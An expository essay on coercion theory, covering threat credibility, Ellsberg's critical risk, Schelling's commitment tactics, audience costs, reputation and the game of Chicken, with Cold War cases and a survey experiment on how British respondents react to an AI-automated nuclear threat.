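# Commitment, credibility and the rationality of irrationality in coercion theory

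## Why some threats are not believed

Coercion is the attempt to influence another party's choice by threatening harm, as when a kidnapper demands a ransom or a government threatens war if its neighbour's troops cross a border. Coercion theory draws on economics, game theory and military strategy to study how such threats work and why they fail. It covers deterrence, which aims to prevent an act, and compellence, which aims to bring one about. American economists and strategists laid its foundations in the late 1950s and the 1960s, chiefly with nuclear war in mind. Researchers who study possible conflicts between advanced AI systems have since borrowed from it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on such conflicts, for example, treats the credibility of threats as a central issue.

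The theory starts from the fact that carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it. Strikers lose wages, and a country that goes to war loses soldiers. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat can no longer get the coercer what it wanted, so it would suffer these losses for nothing. A target that foresees this has a reason to ignore the threat.

### A threat game

Suppose that a coercer demands something worth 4 to each side. The target concedes or refuses. After a refusal the coercer either carries out the threat, which costs the target 10 and the coercer 2, or backs down. Backing down is free in this version of the game, and a good deal will turn on that assumption. Measured from where the two stood before the threat, the payoffs are:

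| Outcome | Coercer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The coercer makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target concedes | +4 | −4 |
| The target refuses and the coercer backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the coercer carries out the threat | −2 | −10 |

A target that believed the threat would give in, since losing 4 is better than losing 10. Game theorists check whether the target should believe it by using backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back. If the target refuses, the coercer gets −2 for carrying out the threat and 0 for backing down, so it backs down. The target can foresee this, so it expects 0 from refusing and −4 from conceding, and it refuses. The coercer can foresee the refusal too, so it gains nothing by making the threat.

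The Nash equilibrium, the older and broader solution concept in game theory, does not rule out threats that the coercer would not carry out. It is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing its own plan alone. If neither side chooses at random, the decisions that follow the threat have two such equilibria. In one, the target refuses and the coercer plans to back down. In the other, the target concedes and the coercer plans to punish any refusal. The coercer loses nothing by planning to punish as long as the target concedes, because it never has to act on the plan, and the target does better to concede and lose 4 than to be punished and lose 10. This second equilibrium depends on a punishment that the coercer would not carry out if the target refused.

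Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some decision onward, and an equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the parties' plans also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. After a refusal, only the coercer has a choice left, and punishing is the worse option, so the plan to punish is not an equilibrium of that subgame. This leaves the equilibrium in which the target refuses. The Effective Altruism Foundation applies the concept to the same kind of threat game and concludes more generally that rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats.

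In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) gave the same reasoning in words. The coercer achieves its aim by making the threat, not by carrying it out, so it has no incentive to carry out the threat after a refusal. But beforehand, the coercer has an incentive to bind itself to do so, if it can.

People do not always behave as backward induction predicts. In the Ultimatum Game, an experiment economists have repeated many times, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people typically reject unfair ones. The Foundation's agenda treats such a rejection as equivalent to carrying out a threat in a single encounter, since the responder gives up money to punish the proposer. It also notes that an agent who deals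 with others repeatedly can gain credibility by doing what it said it would. The backward induction argument therefore applies to a particular situation, in which the parties meet once, know each other's payoffs and care about nothing else. It shows what a coercer has to change to make a threat credible, but it is a poor predictor of how angry people will act.

### The target's critical risk

A real target seldom knows the coercer's payoffs exactly. It may suspect that the coercer is vengeful, or has more at stake than the coercer admits. The threat's credibility is the probability *p*, in the target's judgment, that the coercer will punish a refusal. A target that refuses then loses 10*p* on average, while one that concedes loses 4 for certain. The two losses are equal when *p* is 4/10, a break-even probability called the target's critical risk. Above it, the target does better to concede.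 A coercer can therefore succeed even if the target thinks punishment is less likely than not.

The idea that threats are inherently implausible comes from Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist, who gave a series of public lectures on coercion in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the printed version of the first lecture, analyses a game in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener then accepts the result or punishes. It treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity. In Ellsberg's account, threats are implausible because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational, so the threatener must make them plausible enough to work.

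In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) looked back on the lecture eleven years later and described critical risk as how sure the target must be that the coercer will act before the target would consider yielding. The coercer must make the risk the target perceives higher than the critical risk, by raising the perceived risk, lowering the critical risk, or both.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, had supplied a formula, though for a different problem. The paper, which grew out of the third lecture, asks when the Soviet Union would prefer a surprise nuclear attack to waiting. Waiting is a gamble: it leads to peace if the United States does not attack and to the worst outcome if it does. Striking first has a single, more predictable value. Write *B* for the best result of the gamble, *W* for the worst and *S* for the safer alternative.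 The probability of the bad result that leaves the decision-maker indifferent is

critical risk = (*B* − *S*) / (*B* − *W*).

In the threat game, refusing is the gamble, with *B* = 0 and *W* = −10, and conceding is the safer alternative, with *S* = −4. The formula again gives a critical risk of 4/10. A blackmailer wants the victim's critical risk to be low, whereas Ellsberg wanted the Soviet critical risk in the surprise-attack problem to be high, so that a false alarm would not lead Moscow to strike.

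Under the formula, a target is harder to move when the punishment is smaller or the thing demanded is worth more to it. If the coercer could inflict 20 instead of 10, the critical risk would fall to 0.2. If the thing demanded were worth 9 to the target, the critical risk would rise to 0.9, and a demand worth more than 10 would fail even if punishment were certain. The coercer's own cost of 2 does not enter the calculation. Schelling made this point against the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the party making it. He replied that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the owner of the old car believes it. Once a target believes a threat, the comparison of injuries has no bearing on what it should do. The comparison can still affect whether the target believes the threat, and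 Schelling accepted that a threat may be so large that nobody believes it.

Ellsberg applied the concepts of critical risk and perceived risk to two crises on which he had advised. In October 1962, American threats led the Soviet Union to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. Soviet leaders could comply without endangering their regime, which kept their critical risk down, and a week of visible support from Congress and the allies made President Kennedy's final ultimatum believable. In 1964 and 1965, threats and then bombing failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Hanoi regarded that struggle as vital, so its critical risk was very high. Its perceived risk was low because President Johnson was campaigning in 1964 against an opponent who favoured bombing, and Hanoi understood American politics well. Ellsberg judged that Washington could do very little to change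 either risk.

This is an explanation after the event. Nobody measured the probabilities Hanoi assigned, and an analyst who knows the threat failed can always infer that the perceived risk was too low. Ellsberg himself had doubts about the models, which he attributed to Schelling and Herman Kahn, another leading nuclear strategist of the period. He complained that the models presented conflict as a duel between the president and a single personal foe, and left out the divisions within governments and publics that had muddled the American message. He had already acknowledged in the opening lecture that payoffs and risks are subjective, and that successful blackmail is ultimately an art.

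### Threats, warnings and promises

Everyday speech uses "threat" for two different things. A bank that tells a borrower it will repossess the house if the payments stop is giving a warning, because repossession recovers part of the loan and the bank would do it in its own interest even if it had never mentioned it. A bank that vows to sue over a small overdraft, at a cost far above the debt, is making a threat, because if it had only this debt to consider, it would rather write the money off. In Schelling's example, a landowner warns a trespasser when he says he will call the police, but threatens him when he says he will shoot.

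Changing one payoff in the numerical game turns the threat into a warning. If punishing a refusal brought the coercer +1 instead of −2, the coercer would punish, so by backward induction the target would concede. A warning can still fail, because the borrower may not know that the bank profits from repossession, and the bank may struggle to prove it. But the bank is trying to convey an incentive it already has, whereas a coercer making a threat must create the incentive it wants the target to believe in.

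A coercer can make a threat credible by commitment, a step that removes its own later options or makes them less attractive. If backing down lowered the coercer's payoff by more than 2, it would prefer to carry out the threat in the game. Schelling distinguished an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a party will do, from a threat, which fixes how it will respond to another party's action. A threat therefore works only if the other side has not yet moved, or if the coercer can make it promise in advance how it will move.

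A promise is a commitment to the other party, needed whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. *Credible Commitments*, a text from the University of California, San Diego, notes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails to influence the other side, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. Promises can also lack credibility. Schelling remarked that the legal right to be sued, which sounds like a disadvantage, lets a company borrow, because a lender will not deal with a party it cannot hold to its word. He also described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

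Threats often need to be paired with promises. Schelling imagined one man with a gun and six bullets holding up a group of twenty. The twenty can overwhelm him if six of them are willing to die. He should surrender if he believes that they will otherwise rush him and that they will spare his life if he gives up. But each of the twenty would prefer someone else to go first, and unless they can decide who takes that risk, the gunman has no reason to believe their threat. He can make their problem worse by announcing that he will shoot whoever moves first.

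### The strategists and the bomb

Much of this work came from a small group. History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* describes a circle centred on Harvard University and the RAND Corporation, a California research institute with close ties to the US military. Its members included Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics; Ellsberg; Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory; and Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard and later Richard Nixon's foreign policy adviser. Kahn also worked at RAND. Ellsberg gave two talks on blackmail and madness to Kissinger's Harvard seminar in 1959, before his public lecture series in Boston, "The Art of Coercion". When Harvard's student newspaper reported one of the public lectures as a comment on the Berlin crisis then under way, Ellsberg wrote to the paper to explain that all six lectures were an abstract analysis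 of threats in bargaining. He became an analyst at RAND the same year. According to *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*, a page on his website, he studied there how an American president or a Soviet premier might decide to start a nuclear war.

Deterrence had been central to American strategy for a dozen years when Schelling wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*, yet he found no scientific literature on it comparable to that on inflation or smog. He thought one reason was that the military, unlike medicine or economic policy, had no academic counterpart. Officers were trained to use force, but deterrence required a theory of how to profit from force without using it.

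The United States had committed itself to defending its European allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons, against a Soviet Union that was acquiring the means to destroy American cities in return. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that no one seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops or missiles would defend France. When Winston Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first checked whether this was the best policy. But an opponent might reasonably have expected Britain to calculate before declaring war on Germany over Poland, and to stay out. As a rough approximation, Schelling held that threats to defend the national homeland are credible by nature, while a government must work to make its threats to defend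 places abroad credible.

Nuclear weapons make a threat more frightening but harder to believe. If the loss from punishment rises from 10 to 1,000 for the target and from 2 to 1,000 for the coercer, the target's critical risk drops from 40 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so even a very slight belief that the coercer means it would be enough. But the target also knows that the coercer now has five hundred times as much to gain by breaking its word as it did when punishment would have lost it only 2. Schelling thought that if Soviet leaders really believed the United States would start a general war over every minor infraction, Washington could dictate whatever rules it liked, and the prospect of American ruin would be little comfort to Moscow. The difficulty was making them believe it, because they would expect an American government to reconsider at the last moment and offer what Schelling's children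 called "one more chance", unless it had first made reconsidering impossible.

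## Removing the option to back down

An American government that wanted Moscow to believe it would not reconsider could try to make reconsidering impossible. Schelling had argued in a 1956 essay on bargaining, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. An opponent who knows that a bargainer can retreat has a reason to wait for the retreat, so the option to retreat can be a disadvantage, even though people normally count extra options as an advantage.

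In the threat game, the coercer failed because it could back down without loss after a refusal. Suppose it gives up this option before making its demand. A refusal now leads straight to punishment, in which the coercer loses 2 and the target loses 10. The target therefore concedes, and the coercer gets 4 instead of 0. The coercer has not become any stronger, because punishment would still hurt each side as much as before.

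The coercer takes a gamble by binding itself, because the target may still refuse. The target may value the thing demanded at more than 10, or may not know that the coercer has bound itself. If the probability of a refusal is *q*, the coercer's average payoff from binding itself is 4(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 4 − 6*q*. This is better than making no threat only if *q* is below two thirds. Ellsberg's critical risk formula gives the same threshold, with 4 as the best result, −2 as the worst and 0 as the safer alternative. If punishment would lower the coercer's payoff by 1,000, as in the nuclear version of the game, *q* must be below about 0.4 per cent, so the coercer should bind itself only if it is almost certain that the target will give way.

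### What a commitment needs

Schelling illustrated the requirements with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Even at a price of $16,001, the house would now cost him $21,001, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

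The bet works only if the buyer cannot get out of it. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that the third party will otherwise collect nothing because the seller will accept $16,000. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments merely move the negotiation to someone who may be harder to reach or less willing to concede. Betting with many people at once would make a release more expensive.

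The seller must also know about the bet and understand it. Otherwise the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing and may lose a house he wanted.

Timing matters as much. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. Whoever first uses them to name a price wins, because the other can only accept that price or give up the sale. If they bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Similarly, if the target of a threat has already bound itself to act, the coercer's commitment can only ensure that both suffer.

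### Bridges and the last clear chance

An army with a bridge behind it may retreat across it if the enemy keeps advancing, and an enemy that expects this will keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, it can only fight, and the enemy has to take that into account. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. By the same reasoning, a commander should leave the enemy's bridges standing. Slantchev thinks the Trojans in the *Iliad* got this wrong when they kept trying to burn the Greeks' ships, because they wanted the Greeks to go home.

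The Greek commander Xenophon understood the advantage of cutting off his own retreat while leaving the enemy's open. He placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when facing an attack he had not sought, and he left the defenders a way out when he had to storm a hill. Schelling explained such cases by a doctrine from accident law, the "last clear chance", which holds a party responsible for a collision if it could still have prevented it when the other party no longer could. When two adversaries both dread a collision, the one who leaves the other the last clear chance to prevent it often has the advantage.

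In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island off the Communist-held mainland. They could hardly have evacuated under fire, so they would have had to fight if attacked. Schelling thought that the United States, as Chiang's protector, would probably have had to help them. Chiang had thus exploited the American commitment to protect him, binding the United States as well as himself to defend an island for which the American government seemed reluctant to take risks.

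Slantchev applies the same reasoning to the American choice between an air strike and a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis. In his model, each side loses 10 if there is a war and 15 if it fails to answer a direct military challenge. The Soviet Union would therefore fight after an air strike. After a blockade, it would have to decide whether to send its ships through. If it sent them, the United States would fight to avoid losing 15, so the Soviet Union does better to turn its ships back and lose 2. The United States gains 2 from the blockade and loses 10 from the air strike. Both governments are equally ready to fight in either case, and the options differ only in which side must take the step that starts the war. Slantchev stresses that the model leaves out a great deal. The blockade also did nothing by itself about the missiles already in Cuba.

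### Troops as a tripwire

A government can station soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them. During the Cold War, about 7,000 American troops, in an Allied garrison of 12,000, held West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there. American divisions in Western Europe had a similar role. Washington could still have chosen to stay out of a war, but thousands of American deaths would have made that very hard.

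A garrison also makes an attack unmistakable. Slantchev notes that the Soviet Union could have overcome the American forces in Europe only by attacking in strength, which would have removed any doubt about its intentions. Schelling contrasted this clarity with the vaguer Western commitment to Berlin as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments were able to interpret their obligations as not requiring force.

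Reiter (2025) disputes much of this history in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. He argues that Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to tie their hands, and that adversaries often have little reason to believe that the deaths of a small force would set off a wider war. In Schelling's recollection, however, when the administration asked Congress for authority to station divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued explicitly that they would leave Moscow in no doubt that an attack would automatically involve the United States.

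The two accounts are partly about different things, since a garrison can act as a tripwire whatever its government intended. The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin, which fits Schelling's explanation but does not show how much the garrison contributed, because Soviet leaders might have feared a war over the city even without the garrison.

### Delegation and automatic response

A coercer can also hand the decision to someone who would be more willing to carry out the threat. A motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may not mean it, but an insurance company has to protect its reputation for later claims. Schelling recorded proposals to give German troops control of nuclear weapons, on the grounds that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them against a Soviet invasion. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that the country would fight if attacked, and that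 any contrary instruction, from any source, was enemy propaganda. Schelling thought the order was meant for discipline and morale, but it also gave an invader less to gain by capturing or frightening the Swiss government.

Delegation does not help if the adversary doubts it. Slantchev points out that a dictator may refuse to believe that Congress constrains an American president. Asserting that a response is automatic is not enough either. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". Schelling granted that such a display might intimidate somebody, but he did not think American deterrence should depend on one.

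In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn took the idea to its extreme by imagining a doomsday machine that could kill everyone on earth. It would be linked to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the machine, and nobody could stop it. The threat would be as frightening and as certain as any threat could be, but Kahn rejected the machine because no one could control it.

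Slantchev explains that control matters because a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. If punishment lowers each side's payoff by 1,000, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 200 lowers the coercer's expected payoff by 5, more than the 4 at stake in the threat game. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and did not pass it on. A state that lets a person make this judgment is safer from accidents, but its threat is no longer automatic.

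The nearest real counterpart to Kahn's machine is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that, once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to search for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and, if it found them, checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, it stayed dormant if the links to the General Staff were active. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.

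A human being still had to decide, and Reiter concludes that Perimeter did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war. Perimeter also addressed a narrower problem than the one in the threat game. It made retaliation more likely after an attack that had killed the Soviet leaders, but did nothing to make a threat over Berlin more believable. Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly have served as a public commitment.

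### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

Since no government is known to have coerced another with a fully automatic nuclear system, Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to study how people in a target country might react. They registered their hypotheses in advance. In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, adding only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack.

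Respondents answered questions about this ambiguous warning and then read another version, in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has crossed his line. In the non-automated condition, a human stays in control of the launch. In the automated condition, artificial intelligence systems will launch the weapon if Russia's sensors detect a missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated condition, that the system was on. The experiment therefore assumed that the commitment was visible, which is one of the hardest things to achieve in practice.

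Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). Each member of the public read one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both, in random order. The first version explicitly told respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. To make the test harder, the researchers removed this sentence and its counterpart in the non-automated condition from the later versions. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the non-automated one.

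| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Support for crossing the line | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference (1.61 points) |

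In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line after the automated threat, against 10.9 per cent after the non-automated one. Making the nuclear threat explicit also had a clear effect, whether or not it was automated. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 per cent after the ambiguous warning to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, which would hurt the coercer later. In the first sample, automation did not significantly strengthen either of these reactions.

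The threats affected the MPs less. On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous warning, 38.5 per cent after the non-automated threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Yet their willingness to cross the line was 0.18 points lower on a seven-point scale when the threat was automated.

This does not fit the usual account, in which automation works by making the target more certain of punishment. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented system would give them a better excuse for backing down. Even in the first public sample, perceived credibility accounted for only about a quarter of the effect on willingness to resist. The evidence that automation makes people more willing to yield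 is suggestive at best. The effect was clear in one public sample but not in the other, which used slightly different wording, and it was small among the MPs.

### Making retreat costly

Most commitments let the coercer back down but penalize it for doing so. In the threat game, the penalty must exceed 2 to make the threat credible, and a smaller one is worse than none. With a penalty of 1, the coercer would still rather back down than punish, and the target can work this out. The coercer has then exposed itself to a loss without making its threat more credible.

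Voters might punish a leader who backs down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, a political penalty that grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader's willingness to risk these costs is evidence of resolve, because one who expected to retreat would avoid them. The costs can also lock a leader in by giving him a reason to fight that he did not have at the start. If both leaders become locked in before either has learned how resolved the other is, they go to war. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face higher audience costs, so his model implies that their threats should be more credible. Researchers have tested this prediction against the record of crises.

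Fearon's later article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) contrasts this method, which it calls tying hands, with sinking costs, or spending money in advance on something expensive, such as mobilising troops. In the threat game, if the coercer spends 1 on mobilisation before making its demand, all its later payoffs fall by 1. After a refusal it gets −3 for punishing and −1 for backing down, so it still prefers to back down. The spending therefore gives the coercer no new incentive to punish and can only reveal how much it cares about the prize. A bluffer would spend up to 4 to win a prize it values at 4, so mobilisation is convincing only if it costs more than 4, which only a coercer that values the prize more highly would spend. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands when they can, although doing so makes war more likely.

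Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more kinds of signal: instalment costs, which the sender will incur over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the outset but partly recovers if it carries out the threat. In his experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when they were low.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the audience costs described in Fearon's theory in crises after 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders almost always avoided threats that would have locked them in. They warned of unspecified "grave consequences", or left the time and place of a response open, so that they could later say the threat had not applied. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the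 leader had kept his word. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also argue that authoritarian targets do not understand audience costs in the way the theory assumes. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg analysed a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs.

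Defenders of the theory reply that if audience costs are high, sensible leaders will not bluff, so historians will rarely see a leader incur them. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge this difficulty, so they looked for signs that leaders anticipated such costs as well as for cases in which voters imposed them. But the reply does not explain why leaders keep their threats vague, since a leader who wanted to benefit from audience costs would make the threat as clear as possible.

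Reiter extends this objection to the other ways of tying hands. He argues that states value the freedom to stay out of the wrong war more than the credibility they would gain by giving it up, and that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let its members stay out of a war. He thinks states avoid tying their hands partly because some of the methods would work. Their reluctance fits the calculation at the start. When a coercer would lose 1,000 by punishing the target, it should bind itself only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the target will yield, and few governments can be that sure of an adversary. The penalty for backing down would also have to exceed 1,000, so a president would have to fear losing office more than nuclear war.

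### Reputation for resolve

A government that breaks its word in one dispute may find that nobody believes it in the next. Schelling thought this was the main reason for many American commitments. If Washington let the Soviet Union frighten it out of Berlin, Soviet leaders would stop believing what it said about other places. The need to protect its credibility can make it worthwhile for a government to carry out a threat that would not otherwise be worth carrying out. Slantchev notes that this works only if the parties care enough about the future, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and treat behaviour in one place as evidence about another.

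Political scientists disagree about whether governments treat it that way. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied the crises before the First World War and argued that decision-makers tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances and its firmness to character. If so, a state that backs down seldom gets a reputation for weakness among its adversaries. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the adversary's present power and interests. Khrushchev let several deadlines over Berlin pass without acting, but according to Press, American and British officials did not conclude that his threats were empty.

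Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo responded in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) with a statistical study of international disputes. They found that states which had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that Mercer and Press had looked for reputation's effects at the wrong stage. If reputation influences which states others dare to challenge, much of its effect comes before a crisis begins and will not appear in leaders' discussions during the crisis. The two sets of findings would then be compatible, since a retreat may invite later challenges even if officials say little about the past during a crisis. But a statistical association cannot fully rule out that some states both back down and attract challenges because they are weak in ways the data do not capture.

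### When both sides commit

So far, only one side has been able to bind itself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Slantchev analyses a crisis with the following payoffs. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B drives straight on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight on** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

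Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each drives straight with probability 1/5, so they crash 4 per cent of the time and each gets an average payoff of −0.2. If one driver throws out the steering wheel while the other watches, the other swerves and the first driver gets a payoff of 1.

Now suppose that both drivers must decide at the same moment whether to throw out the wheel, and that each then sees what the other has done. If neither has thrown it out, they play the original game. A driver who throws out the wheel gets −5 if the other has done the same and 1 if not. A driver who keeps it gets −1 if the other has thrown it out and −0.2 on average if not. When each throws out the wheel with probability *b*, the two choices are equally good if

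−5*b* + (1 − *b*) = −*b* − 0.2(1 − *b*),

which gives *b* = 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The probability of a crash rises from 4 to about 7.7 per cent, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.2 to about −0.38. A device that helps a driver who alone has it makes both worse off when both have it.

The danger is greatest when there is an advantage in moving first. Slantchev finds this pattern in July 1914, when the great powers' mobilisation plans were very hard to reverse. Russia could not convert a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary into a full one, so it ordered full mobilisation, which also threatened Germany. Germany's plan called for an attack on Belgium within two days of starting to mobilise, which left almost no time to negotiate. Historians still disagree about how much these timetables were to blame and how much the governments' aims were.

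Schelling saw that the risk of both sides committing themselves can discourage either from doing so. This makes a crash less likely, but it also makes commitment less useful, because a cautious coercer will hold back when the other side might be binding itself too.

### Missed messages and small steps

A commitment cannot influence a target that does not know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet told the Americans. In Korea in 1950, as American forces advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, the Chinese government tried to warn Washington that it would fight rather than let them occupy all of North Korea. The Americans missed the warning, misunderstood it or did not believe it. China then sent its armies in secretly. Schelling observed that this gave them a stunning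 tactical advantage but no chance to deter. If they had entered early and openly, the American-led command might have been content to stop.

A threat has to reach its target to work, so the target may try to make itself unreachable. Schelling remarked that a racketeer cannot sell protection if he never finds his customer at home. But the customer has to be out before the racketeer commits himself, because after that the racketeer is bound to carry out the threat even if the customer never heard it.

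A target that believes a threat can still look for a way around it. Schelling gave the example of a child told not to go into the water, who sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts to wade, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this "salami tactics", after taking one thin slice at a time. Suppose a piece of territory is worth 4 to its defender, who would suffer losses of 2 in resisting an intrusion. The defender would fight for the whole territory, but if the intruder takes it in eight slices worth 0.5 each, no single slice is worth fighting over. Resisting the first slice makes sense only if it would also discourage the intruder from taking the rest.

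A commitment with a sharp boundary is harder to get around, which is one reason the Western garrison in Berlin was hard to outmanoeuvre. But few commitments have such boundaries, and a government that promised war over every trespass would have to fight whenever a few drunken soldiers wandered across a border. Schelling suggested reacting to some minor violations and not others, with no pattern the intruder could learn, so that the intruder would have some reason to avoid them all.

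## Threats that raise the risk of disaster

Schelling's advice to answer small trespasses unpredictably uses chance to keep an intruder cautious. Chance can also help a coercer whose only punishment is too terrible to carry out. Suppose the coercer in the threat game can punish a refusal only by starting a nuclear war, in which each side would lose 100. Nobody would believe it would choose such a war over something worth 4. But it can put its bombers on alert, send troops into a disputed area or stop the other side's ships, and any of these steps might lead to a war that neither government wants. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

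Such a threat works if the target would rather give way than bear the risk, but the coercer has to bear the risk too. Ellsberg's formula for critical risk covers both sides if its terms become winning, backing down and disaster:

critical risk = (win − back down) / (win − disaster).

For the coercer, winning is worth 4, backing down 0 and disaster −100, so its critical risk is 4/104, or about 3.8 per cent. The target gets 0 if it wins, because it only keeps what it has, and loses 4 if it backs down, so its critical risk is 4/100, or 4 per cent. The target can bear slightly more risk because disaster would leave it only 96 worse off than backing down, while the coercer would be 100 worse off.

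### Using a lottery to shrink a threat

A successful threat never has to be carried out, so a coercer who is sure of success has no reason to prefer a small one. Schelling gave the example of a man who holds a grenade, though tear gas would be enough for him. If he knows that the others will comply, he may as well threaten to blow everyone up. But he may have misjudged them, they may not have heard him, or they may have already committed themselves. If he threatens only some chance of setting off the grenade, he reduces the expected harm to himself if the threat fails.

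The risk he threatens must exceed the target's critical risk, because otherwise even a target that believes him will refuse. Any further increase only makes failure more expensive. Suppose that the coercer in the numerical game threatens a 5 per cent risk of war, and that the target keeps the prize if it refuses and no war follows. After a refusal the coercer loses 5 on average. If *c* is the probability that the target concedes, the coercer gains from making the threat when

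4*c* − 5(1 − *c*) > 0,

which means that *c* must exceed 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The same calculation for other risks gives the following figures.

| Risk of war after a refusal | Coercer's average payoff after a refusal | Chance of concession must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (the target is indifferent) | −4 | 50% |
| 5% | −5 | 56% |
| 20% | −20 | 83% |
| 100% | −100 | 96% |

These figures assume that the chance of concession does not depend on the size of the threat. That is reasonable if the main danger is that the message will not arrive, but less so if targets differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Schelling compared them to burglars, some of whom are deterred by a small chance of arrest and others only by a large one. A larger threat would then succeed more often, and the best risk to threaten might be well above the minimum.

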